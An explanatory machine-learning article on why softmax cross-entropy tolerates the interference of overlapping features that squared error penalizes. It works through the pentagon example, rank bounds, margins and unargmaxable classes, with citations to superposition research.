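# Why softmax cross-entropy tolerates interference that squared error penalizes

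## Overlapping features and the two losses

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which holds a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Squared error and softmax cross-entropy are two of the most common losses. Squared error compares every output with a target value. Softmax cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers and language models, converts the outputs into probabilities and depends on the probability of the correct answer. When a layer has to hold more items than it has dimensions, the items overlap and each one makes the others harder to read accurately. The two losses treat this interference differently.

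### Features, width and interference

The number of dimensions of a layer is its width, d. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the layer's d-dimensional space: "is written in French", say, or "mentions a dog". In the last layer of a classifier, each class has such a direction. If there are n features, and feature j has the direction wⱼ and occurs with strength xⱼ, the layer holds the weighted sum

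h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, so if there are n directions and n is larger than d, some must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. The overlaps can be small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a mathematical result that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The paper proposes superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which make it hard to work out what a network computes. Classifiers can also have more classes than dimensions. A language model, for example, usually scores tens of thousands of word pieces from a vector with far fewer entries.

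Overlap alone is a weak criterion for superposition, since any set with more vectors than dimensions has it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore also requires that a single decoder be able to recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The survey also distinguishes superposition from the mixed responses of individual neurons. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features remain perpendicular and don't interfere with each other.

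The simplest way to recover a feature is a linear readout, which multiplies the layer's vector h by a readout vector vᵢ, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Substituting the sum above for h splits the result in two:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

The first term is the signal, the part that depends on feature i itself. The sum is interference (or crosstalk), the amount that other active features add to the readout of feature i because their directions are not perpendicular to vᵢ. Shi and colleagues add a term for any part of h that the features do not account for. That term is zero in the simple models below. Many toy models also use a tied readout, where vᵢ and wᵢ are the same vector. If the directions have length one, the coefficient of each interference term is then the cosine of the angle between two features.

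### Five features in a plane

For example, five unit vectors in a plane (n = 5, d = 2) can be spaced 72 degrees apart, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. Each vector then has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with cosine 0.309, and two more distant vectors at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.809.

Now let feature 1 be active with strength 1 and the rest be absent. With tied readouts, the five outputs, in order around the pentagon, are

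(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The correct output vector would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but all four absent features have nonzero readouts. Two are positive, and two are negative with magnitudes not far below the signal's. The active feature still has the largest readout, and by symmetry this is true whichever feature is active.

This holds only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, interference reduces each one's output to 0.191. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.309 from each, giving it an output of 0.618. Picking the largest output would therefore identify a feature that is absent. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active, so two are seldom active together. Roe and Goldstein's *alternative models of superposition* gives figures for five independent features that are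 each active 5 per cent of the time. Exactly one is active on about 20 per cent of inputs, and more than one on about 2 per cent. In a classifier with one correct class per input, correct answers never collide.

### Two ways to score the same outputs

Squared error takes the difference between each output and its target, squares it and adds the squares up:

squared error = Σᵢ (outputᵢ − targetᵢ)²

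Dividing by the number of outputs gives the mean squared error (MSE). An output that is too high adds exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount, for the correct class and the others alike. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Cross-entropy loss*, show what this means for a classifier. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the target is (1, 0, 0). The outputs (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1) both have an MSE of 1, even though the first puts the correct class far ahead and the second puts it last.

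Cross-entropy begins by treating the outputs as logits, raw scores with no fixed scale. Softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The loss on one input is then −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, and the training loss is the average over inputs. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* derives the same formula from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Software usually computes the softmax as part of the loss. The documentation for PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* specifies unnormalized logits as the input, which may be negative and need not sum to one.

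Cross-entropy works out to about 0.09 for Fleuret's good prediction, (2, −1, −1), and 1.86 for the bad one, (0, 1, 1), whereas squared error is the same for both. For the pentagon with feature 1 as the correct class, softmax gives probabilities of 0.429, 0.215, 0.070, 0.070 and 0.215, so the cross-entropy is 0.846.

Binary cross-entropy is easily confused with softmax cross-entropy, but it treats interference differently because its outputs do not compete. It passes each logit separately through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and treats the result as the probability that the corresponding feature is present. PyTorch implements it as *BCEWithLogitsLoss*. The loss for one output is −log σ(z) if the feature is present and −log(1 − σ(z)) if it is absent. This suits inputs in which several features may be active together, but it also means that every absent feature adds its own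 term to the loss. In the pentagon, an absent neighbour with a readout of 0.309 adds 0.860, compared with 0.693 for a readout of zero and 0.368 for a distant feature's readout of −0.809. A strong signal elsewhere does not reduce these amounts as it would under softmax cross-entropy, where all the logits share one denominator.

### The 2022 toy model and its ReLU

Most of the recent work on superposition descends from the model that Elhage and colleagues built to show that it occurs at all. Their inputs are synthetic. Each of n features is zero with some probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses the n values into a narrower layer, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again, so the readout is a tied one. The model then adds a bias bᵢ to each output and applies a ReLU, the function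 that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network is trained to reconstruct its input, with squared error weighted by each feature's importance. Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. A network trained at 90 per cent sparsity represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

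Elhage and colleagues also trained the same model without the ReLU. However sparse the inputs were, that linear version kept only as many features as it had dimensions. The ReLU therefore makes the difference, and the reason is visible in the pentagon's readouts. Applied to (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) with no bias, it returns (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309). The two largest errors have gone, and the squared error drops from 1.5 to 0.19. In general, when a single feature i is active at full strength, the interference on an absent feature j contributes

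(importance of j) × ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

to the loss, which is zero whenever the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive. Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" in this one-feature case. A triangle of three features in the plane gets the full benefit. Every overlap is −0.5, the ReLU removes all of them, and, as Shi and colleagues note, the recovery of a single feature is exact at any strength. (Their example also has a limit: three features active at equal strength cancel out completely, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one.)

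The pentagon still has its positive overlaps of 0.309. A negative bias can push these small positive numbers below zero, where the ReLU removes them too, but it also reduces the signal. Lengthening the vectors to a squared length of 1.447 and setting every bias to −0.447 makes the output exactly right for a feature of strength 1, but a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as 0.276. This trade-off is presumably why the trained pentagons in the 2022 paper have only a slight negative bias, with somewhat longer vectors to compensate.

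The 2022 results are therefore awkward evidence about squared error, because they show its effect in combination with an output function that removes most of the interference before the loss is computed. Shi and colleagues give a case in which the output function's effect can be calculated exactly. Two features, each either on or off, point in opposite directions along a single line, and each is on with probability p. A ReLU readout fails only when both are on, and the share of each feature's variance that it recovers approaches 100 per cent as p shrinks. The best linear readout recovers exactly half at every p. Both cases use squared error and the same stored vectors.

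Roe and Goldstein view the five-feature model as a kind of classifier and argue that the ReLU brings the loss closer to zero without helping to identify the largest output. This is true of the pentagon when one feature is active, since the correct feature already has the largest value before the ReLU is applied. They then trained a model with no ReLU and with a loss on the target feature alone. A commenter on their post objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network must be able to read its features with little error as well as store them. The objection is persuasive where later layers depend on how strongly a feature is present, or on its absence. It applies less well to softmax cross-entropy, which Roe and Goldstein cite as part of their motivation because it uses only the probability of the target class. The inactive classes still affect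 that probability because their logits appear in its denominator.

In *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, Linda and Phil describe the effective loss of the 2022 model as something other than plain squared error. They make a cleaner comparison by holding the network fixed and changing the loss, using a linear network with no ReLU or bias. This setup is also closer to the last layer of an ordinary classifier, where the logits go straight into the softmax. Nothing there sets negative logits to zero, so any tolerance such a classifier has for interference must come from the loss.

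With feature 1 again correct, replacing the interference-free outputs (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) with the pentagon's five raw outputs raises the squared error from 0 to 1.5 but lowers the cross-entropy from 0.905 to 0.846. The cross-entropy falls because the two strongly negative logits reduce the softmax denominator by more than the two positive interfering logits increase it. These values are for fixed outputs, and training under either loss would change the lengths and angles of the vectors. But the overlaps are identical in the two calculations, which raises the question of why they increase the squared error but can add little or nothing to the cross-entropy.

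## What squared error charges for overlap

The pentagon's squared error of 1.5 came from using the same unit-length vectors as both feature directions and readouts. Training with squared error can learn separate readouts and rearrange the features, and both changes affect the loss. But the loss cannot fall below a minimum that depends only on the number of features and the width.

### The n − d bound

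Suppose a linear readout with no bias receives the n one-hot inputs. Let M be the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ·wⱼ. Column j of M lists the outputs when only feature j is active, and the correct outputs are column j of the identity matrix I. The total squared error over the n inputs is therefore the sum of the squared entries of M − I.

All the outputs pass through a d-dimensional layer, so M has rank at most d. This means that M maps at least n − d mutually perpendicular unit vectors to zero. If u is one of them, then (M − I)u = −u, which has squared length 1. Now extend these vectors to a full set of n perpendicular unit vectors. The squared lengths of (M − I)u over any such set add up to the sum of the squared entries of M − I, so

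total squared error ≥ n − d

or 1 − d/n per input on average. Equality requires M to map exactly n − d of the vectors to zero and leave the other d unchanged. A matrix that does this is an orthogonal projection of rank d, and every such projection attains the bound.

Any feature directions that span the layer can reach this minimum with the right readout. If W is the matrix with columns wⱼ, the readout vectors are the columns of (WWᵀ)⁻¹W, which makes M equal to Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W, an orthogonal projection. For the pentagon, this shrinks every readout vector to 0.4 of its length. The outputs for feature 1 become (0.4, 0.124, −0.324, −0.324, 0.124), and the squared error falls from 1.5 to 0.6. No other arrangement of five features in two dimensions has a lower average error.

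*Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification* (Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak, 2020) gives a form of this bound for a linear classifier that maps class centres to labels. Shi and colleagues state it in their 2026 survey for uncorrelated features with zero mean and equal variance. The result also holds for one-hot inputs, even though their mean is not zero. Without a bias term, the expected error depends on the inputs only through the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ. In both settings, these averages are zero when i ≠ j and have the same value for every feature when i = j.

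### A three-way tie

With three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1 in total, or 1/3 per input. Three different arrangements reach it. One places the features at the corners of a triangle, another gives features 1 and 2 the same direction, and the last leaves out feature 3.

| Arrangement | Outputs, feature 1 active | Outputs, feature 2 active | Outputs, feature 3 active | Squared errors | Average |
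|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Features 1 and 2 merged | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |
| Feature 3 dropped | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The diagonal of M shows how each arrangement divides up the error. For an orthogonal projection, the squared error on input i is 1 − Mᵢᵢ. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, call Mᵢᵢ the leverage of feature i. The leverages always add up to d, so a feature can gain accuracy only if others lose the same amount. Any values between 0 and 1 that add up to d are possible, which puts a continuum of equally good solutions between the three in the table. (This assumes that all features occur equally often. Otherwise, dropping the rarest ones is cheapest.)

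Linda and Phil found these ties case by case. For a single active feature, they calculated the loss for dropping some features, for putting several on one neuron, for the triangle, and for a tetrahedron in three dimensions. The losses were equal at the same n and d. They conjectured that every embedding that uses all d dimensions has the same minimum loss, provided the readout is tuned to it. They had no proof that they trusted, but the rank argument proves the conjecture. The conjecture also fits their small training runs, where squared error produced embeddings with no clear pattern.

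Random directions came out worse than Linda and Phil's other cases, which seemed to break the rule. They suspected the cause was using one scale for all the readouts, when crowded features need a smaller scale than isolated ones. This is only part of the cause. With 100 random directions in 50 dimensions and each readout parallel to its feature, the average error is about 0.66, and giving each readout its own best scale hardly changes it. Reaching the minimum of 0.5 also requires turning the readouts away from the features that interfere most.

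### What a bias adds

Adding a constant to each output lowers the minimum by exactly 1. The entries of every one-hot input sum to 1, so the n inputs vary around their average in only n − 1 directions. The bias can reproduce the average, (1/n, …, 1/n), which leaves the layer to carry the variation. Repeating the rank argument with n − 1 directions instead of n gives

minimum total squared error with a bias = n − 1 − d

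for any d up to n − 1. A bias is therefore worth one extra dimension. Linda and Phil make a similar point when they note that a network without a bias can give up one neuron to get a constant, which matters little when the layer is wide.

A bias matters a lot in small examples. Adding 1/3 to each of the triangle's outputs turns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) into (1, 0, 0), so three classes fit into two dimensions with no error. The same is true whenever n = d + 1. For the pentagon, a bias of 0.2 changes the outputs to (0.6, 0.324, −0.124, −0.124, 0.324) and reduces the squared error from 0.6 to 0.4 per input.

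The bias also changes which arrangements have equal error. With three classes in two dimensions, a class whose vector has length zero can now be recovered, because its output can be 1 minus the sum of the other two. Merging two classes still gives a total squared error of 1, since the layer holds the same vector for both. Merging becomes competitive again with more classes. Five classes grouped as two pairs and a single, with the three groups at the corners of a triangle, have a squared error of 0.4 per input, the same as the pentagon.

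Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, which could in principle break such ties. In *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, Tirer and Bruna (2022) worked out the optimum for a layer with at least as many dimensions as classes. They treated the last-layer vectors as free variables and applied the penalty to them too. At the optimum, the class vectors are perpendicular if the layer has no bias; otherwise they form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle, and each bias is 1/n.

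*Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) extended this to stacks of linear layers, including stacks with a layer too narrow for the classes. Unless the penalty is strong enough to drive all the weights to zero, the optimal outputs are proportional to a best rank-d approximation of the identity matrix or, with a bias, of the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry. For n = d + 1 with a bias, this leaves only the simplex. For larger n there are many best approximations, because all the nonzero singular values of the matrix being approximated are equal. Weight decay therefore shrinks the outputs but does not favour the pentagon over the three groups.

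### The price of a larger correct output

The minimum of n − d depends on shrinking the correct outputs. Their average at the optimum without a bias is d/n, or 0.4 for the pentagon, even though the target is 1. Raising them would bring them closer to the target, but it would raise the interference by the same factor. If the correct output is c and the other outputs keep their proportions to it, the pentagon's squared error is

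(1 − c)² + 1.5c²

The squared error is 0.6 at c = 0.4, 1.5 at c = 1 and 7 at c = 2. Above c = 1, the correct output itself adds to the error. Even with no interference, outputs of (3, 0, 0) for class 1 have a squared error of 4, while (0, 0, 0), which contains no information about the class, has an error of only 1.

The three-way tie disappears if the correct outputs have to equal 1. Borobia and colleagues prove that the squared interference then adds up to at least n(n − d)/d, and that with the best readouts a set of features reaches this minimum only if all leverages are equal. For three features in two dimensions, the total is 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the merged pair. A dropped feature cannot meet the condition, since no readout can turn a zero vector into an output of 1. Merging and dropping therefore tie with spreading out because the correct output is allowed to shrink, which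 adds a known amount of squared error.

The tie also holds only for the exponent 2. Fourth powers penalize one large error more than several small ones, and the averages for the outputs in the table become 1/27 for the triangle, 1/12 for the merged pair and 1/3 for the dropped feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) observed a similar contrast in a harder task in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained networks with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Under squared error, the networks learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With each of the five larger loss exponents tested, from 2.5 to 8, the networks spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features.

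The rank argument explains why ignoring half the features is nearly optimal there. The 100 outputs are linear functions of 50 neurons, and at the sparsity used, no network of this shape could lower the squared error by more than about 1 per cent. The argument does not explain why training reached that solution rather than another near the minimum. Linda and Phil think squared error gives no incentive for superposition, so any other pressure in the setup can determine the outcome.

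### High loss and correct answers

Classifiers trained with squared error often work well despite these minimum losses. A classifier needs only the correct output to be the largest, and shrinking the pentagon's outputs or adding the same bias to each leaves the correct class first. More generally, at the minimum without a bias, if the leverages are equal, the correct class always comes first unless two classes share a direction.

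This guarantee does not hold when the leverages are unequal. With three classes in two dimensions, the outputs can also be (0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average squared error is again 1/3, but the classifier labels every example of class 1 as class 2. The loss alone therefore does not determine the accuracy, and minimizing it does not ensure a good ranking.

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020), the best-known practical comparison of the two losses, predates the recent work on superposition. It covers 28 language, speech and vision tasks, mostly with settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy. Squared error was at least as accurate on 22 of them. The clearest exception was the EfficientNet image classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where squared error reached 74.6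 per cent accuracy and cross-entropy reached 77.0.

Hui and Belkin applied squared error to the raw outputs because a softmax layer seemed to impede training. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In its model, learning with squared error on softmax probabilities is n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p) times as fast as with cross-entropy, where n is the number of classes and p is the probability of the correct class. At the start of training p is 1/n, which makes this factor 1/n as well, so with 1,000 classes learning begins a thousand times more slowly.

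They also changed the loss for most tasks with 42 or more classes. For the two tasks with 42 and 52 classes, they raised the correct class's target from 1 to 15. For those with 1,000 classes, they raised it to 30 and multiplied the correct class's squared error by 15. Their list of settings shows no rescaling for enwik8, a text-prediction task with 204 classes, where squared error reached 76.7 per cent against 77.5 for cross-entropy. In the linear model above, a larger target only scales up the outputs and leaves the ties intact, but the extra weight breaks them. With a weight of 15 and a target of 1, the average loss for three classes in two dimensions is 0.48 for the triangle, 0.63 for the merged pair and 5 for the dropped class. The modified loss is therefore closer to one that holds the correct output at 1, and it favours spreading the classes out.

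Demirkaya and colleagues had already tried such a weight on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Plain squared error stayed below 20 per cent test accuracy, even after an extensive search for a good learning rate. Giving the correct class about ten times the weight of each incorrect class raised accuracy to around 65 per cent, much closer to that of cross-entropy. When they used only 25 of the classes, plain squared error fitted the training data perfectly, but cross-entropy still had the best test accuracy.

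Overlap forced by a narrow layer cannot explain that failure, because the network, WideResNet 28-10, has 640 dimensions in its last layer for 100 classes. Demirkaya and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimization. Many of Hui and Belkin's networks also had more dimensions than classes. ResNet-50, which scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet with squared error and 76.1 with cross-entropy, has 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes, and the language model BERT has at least 768 for tasks with no more than 20. The minimum squared error is zero in all these cases. The near-equal accuracies are good evidence that squared error can train classifiers, but they do not show how the two losses compare when there are more classes than dimensions.

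## Margins and rankings

The squared error of a linear readout of n classes from d dimensions cannot fall below n − d. Softmax cross-entropy has no such minimum because it depends only on the differences between logits. With the pentagon's five vectors, it can get arbitrarily close to zero without changing the angles between them.

### Cross-entropy in terms of margins

Let y be the correct class. Dividing the top and bottom of its softmax probability by exp(z_y) leaves only differences of the form z_y − zₖ. Each is a margin, the lead of the correct class over competitor k. Writing it as mₖ gives

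cross-entropy = log(1 + Σₖ≠y exp(−mₖ))

Each incorrect class adds one positive term to the sum. The term is 1 if the class's logit equals the correct class's logit, 0.0067 if it is 5 lower, and 7.4 if it is 2 higher.

Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the margins nor the cross-entropy loss. For example, adding 0.809 to the pentagon's outputs (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) gives (1.809, 1.118, 0, 0, 1.118). The cross-entropy is 0.846 for both lists, while the squared error rises from 1.5 to 3.15. The two distant classes receive strong negative interference in the first list and apparently none in the second, but the predicted probabilities are identical because softmax doesn't treat a logit of zero differently from any other value. For the same reason, a bias shared by all classes, which reduced the pentagon's squared error from 0.6 to 0.4, has no effect on the cross-entropy.

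If the correct logit is held fixed, lowering a competitor's logit always lowers the cross-entropy, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is the competitor's probability, which is always positive. Squared error penalizes a readout of −0.809 as much as one of 0.809. In the 2022 toy model, negative interference added no loss only because the ReLU removed it. Under cross-entropy, negative interference gives a lower loss than no interference.

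Positive interference raises the cross-entropy by an amount that depends on how far ahead the correct class is. If the correct logit is 1, moving a competitor from 0 to 0.309 increases its term from 0.368 to 0.501. If the correct logit is 10, the same move increases the term from 0.000045 to 0.000062. Squared error rises by 0.095 in both cases.

### The pentagon at larger scales

A linear layer cannot usually raise the correct logit alone, since lengthening the vectors multiplies the interference too. The common factor is the logit scale, a. At scale a, the pentagon's margins are 0.691a over the two neighbours and 1.809a over the two distant classes, so

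cross-entropy = log(1 + 2exp(−0.691a) + 2exp(−1.809a))

The table compares this with five perpendicular unit vectors at the same scale, which need five dimensions. Squared error uses a target of 1 for the correct class.

| Scale a | Pentagon: smallest margin | Pentagon: correct probability | Pentagon: cross-entropy | Perpendicular: cross-entropy | Pentagon: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
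| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.429 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.643 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 0.940 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 231 |

At a = 0 all logits are equal, so the prediction is a uniform guess. The cosines between the vectors are the same in every later row, but the interference grows with a. By a = 10, each neighbour receives a logit of 3.09 that an interference-free layer would keep at zero. This raises the cross-entropy only slightly because the correct logit has grown to 10.

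The table also shows that overlap lowers the cross-entropy, as it did earlier from 0.905 to 0.846, only up to a scale of about a = 1.9. When all the margins are small, the loss depends mainly on their average, which is larger for the pentagon (1.25a) than for the perpendicular vectors (a). When they are large, the loss comes almost entirely from the nearest competitors, and the pentagon's smallest margin is only 0.691a. At a = 10, the pentagon's loss is still small, but it is about eleven times that of the perpendicular vectors.

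The smallest margin between five unit class vectors is largest when they form a regular simplex in four dimensions, where every cosine is −1/4 and every margin is 1.25a. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on face recognition, states that the smallest margin between n unit class vectors in d dimensions is at most n/(n − 1) times the scale, and that it can reach this limit only if n is at most d + 1.

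### Where the ranking is enough

Cross-entropy depends on the margins between logits, while accuracy depends only on how often the correct class ranks first. In the pentagon, the correct class ranks first at every positive scale, but the loss falls from nearly 1.609 to nearly zero as the scale grows. Multiplying all logits by ten preserves their order but changes every margin, so it changes cross-entropy but not accuracy. Adding a constant to all logits changes every value but preserves the margins, so it affects neither. Squared error generally changes under both operations.

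A wrong prediction can have a lower cross-entropy than a right one. Suppose class 1 is correct. With logits (0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0), it ranks first and the loss is 1.60. With logits (0, 0.01, −10, −10, −10), it ranks second, but the loss is only 0.70 because three of the four competitors have almost no probability. A loss below log 2, or 0.693, guarantees that the correct class ranks first, because its probability is then more than a half. A loss above log n, where n is the number of classes, guarantees that it does not. Between these values, the loss on a single input doesn't determine whether the correct class ranks first.

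The smallest margin, m, confines the loss more tightly:

log(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (n − 1)exp(−m))

If m is positive, multiplying all logits by a growing factor drives both bounds to zero. If m is negative, the loss grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the factor. If r competitors tie with the correct class for first place, the loss approaches log(1 + r). The ranking therefore determines the loss only in the limit of large scale. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) likewise note that in next-word prediction, once the single correct token ranks first, increasing the scale sends its probability to 1. They add that correct ranking and a large scale are not enough when several tokens are equally likely, because the logits of those tokens must also be equal.

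Training can increase the scale, as the next section explains, but the scale always remains finite. The important quantity in practice is therefore the ratio of the smallest margin to the scale, which crowding reduces.

### A hundred classes on a circle

If a correct ranking were sufficient, two dimensions would be enough for any number of classes. Suppose the class vectors are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and the layer's vector equals one of them. Its dot product with that class is 1 and with every other class is less than 1, so any class can rank first. Zucchet and colleagues prove a more general result: 2k dimensions suffice to represent k equally likely answers from a vocabulary of any size, provided that the earlier layers can supply the ideal vector for each input. The two-dimensional case corresponds to k = 1, a single certain answer.

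The smallest margin on the circle is

a(1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ 2π²a/n²

At a fixed scale a, doubling the number of classes n cuts the margin to about a quarter, so a has to grow with n² to keep the margin constant. For 100 classes and a margin of 5, a must be about 2,500. The cross-entropy is then 0.013, nearly all of it from the two adjacent classes, because the logits of the next two are about 20 below the correct class's logit. With 1,000 classes, the same margin would need a scale of about 250,000.

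At a more ordinary scale of 10, the circle still ranks all 100 classes correctly, but it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.078. The cross-entropy is 2.55, compared with 4.61 for guessing. A classifier can therefore have perfect accuracy but a poor loss.

Wang and colleagues fix the lengths of both the class vectors and the layer's vectors, which makes the scale a setting that the designer chooses. They derive a lower bound on the scale needed for a given probability P at the centre of each class:

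a ≥ ((n − 1)/n) log((n − 1)P/(1 − P))

For 100 classes and P = 0.99, the lower bound on the scale is 9.1, but reaching it requires a simplex, which takes 99 dimensions. On the circle, the same probability requires a scale of about 2,680.

Wang and colleagues used photographs of eight people and two-dimensional features in a small demonstration. Eight evenly spaced classes have a margin of at most 0.29 at unit scale. Ordinary softmax training left ambiguous boundaries between the people. Wang and colleagues then subtracted a fixed amount from the correct class's cosine during training, which forces the network to leave a gap between classes. The gaps widened as they raised this amount from 0.1 to 0.2. Subtracting it also improved recognition of people who were absent from the training data. For these people, a system has to compare faces by cosine similarity, so a large scale does not help.

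When many vectors are arranged around a circle, small differences in length can also change which one gives the largest output. With 100 classes, if a vector is more than about 0.2 per cent shorter than both its neighbours, one of them gives a larger output for every input. Something close to this happened in Roe and Goldstein's *alternative models of superposition*. They put 100 features into two dimensions, with a loss on the target feature alone and weak random activity in the others. In the run they show, only 31 features produced the largest output when presented by themselves. The others failed because an adjacent vector was slightly longer. Making the inputs sparser raised the number above 50. A commenter asked why evenly spaced vectors would not allow any number of features. Roe replied that they should if the other inputs are inactive, and that he had found no clear limit in that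 case.

A larger scale does not make the ranking more secure against changes in the layer's vector. The boundary between two of the 100 classes is 1.8 degrees from each, so a sideways shift of about 3 per cent of the vector's length can change the answer at any scale. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies such shifts in linear networks trained with cross-entropy to more than 95 per cent accuracy, including one with seven classes in two dimensions. In theory, the small input change that most reduces the margin between two classes points along the difference of their readout vectors, mapped back to the input through the first layer. Attacks found by a standard gradient search had an average cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

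### More room in higher dimensions

The n² scaling is specific to the circle, where every class has two close neighbours. Classes are far less crowded in higher-dimensional layers. As another commenter on Roe and Goldstein's post pointed out, the dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 50 dimensions this is 0.14, so the margin over a typical competing class is close to the full scale.

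The 100 random unit vectors in 50 dimensions had an average squared error of 0.66 with parallel readouts. At a scale of 10, their average cross-entropy is about 0.012, compared with 2.55 for the circle and 0.0045 for 100 perpendicular vectors. So halving the number of dimensions from 100 to 50 raises the loss by less than 0.01, even with random, untrained directions.

The room also grows quickly with width. For n random unit vectors, the probability that any pair has a cosine above t is at most

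(n²/2) exp(−dt²/2)

If t = 1/2, every margin must be at least half the scale. For 10,000 classes, 179 dimensions achieve this with probability at least 99 per cent, and for 100,000 classes, 216 dimensions are enough. The number of classes can therefore grow exponentially with the width at a given relative margin.

The scale a still has to rise a little as the number of classes grows, because each competitor adds a term to the sum. If every margin is at least a/2, the cross-entropy is below n × exp(−a/2), so a only has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep the loss low. For the 10,000 classes, a scale of 28 brings the loss below 0.01. On a circle, the same number of classes would need a scale of about 25 million to reach a margin of 5.

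Language models have much more room than these examples. Stevinson and colleagues give figures for Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) from 4,096 dimensions. If its token vectors were random and of equal length, there would be a 99 per cent chance that no two had a cosine above 0.12. Trained vectors are not random, and they differ in length, which creates a problem that increasing the scale cannot solve.

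### Classes that can never win

A layer with fewer than n − 1 dimensions cannot produce every ordering of its n classes. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) tabulates how many orderings remain. Five classes in two dimensions without biases can appear in 20 of the 120 possible orders if their vectors are in general position. Vectors that form a regular pentagon allow only 10, because each side of the pentagon is parallel to a diagonal. This does not affect accuracy, since each class comes first in two of the 10.

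Other arrangements leave a class with no first places. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, or equivalently the set of their weighted averages. Suppose that class c lies in the convex hull of the other class vectors, so that

w_c = Σₖ λₖwₖ, with all λₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ λₖ = 1

If the weight vector w_c is a weighted average of the other classes' weight vectors, then for any layer vector h, the logit w_c·h is the same weighted average of the other logits. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so class c can at best tie for the largest logit. Conversely, if w_c lies outside the convex hull of the others, a hyperplane separates it from them, and an h perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward w_c's side, gives class c the largest logit. When the weight vectors are distinct and have equal length, none lies in the hull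 of the others, so every class on the circle can have the largest logit.

The simplest example is the pentagon with a sixth class added at the zero vector. The sixth class's logit is always 0, and the other five logits sum to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. The sixth class's probability is therefore at most 1/6, and its cross-entropy is at least log 6, or 1.79. In general, a class whose logit is never strictly the largest has a probability of at most 1/2 and a loss of at least 0.693 on each of its examples. Raising the scale increases the loss unless the class ties for the largest logit.

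Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the bound for language models and looked for affected words in six small ones. The models had widths of 50, 100 and 200 and used the WikiText-2 corpus, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An exact test for hull membership was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate test, which flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model, with the fewest at width 200.

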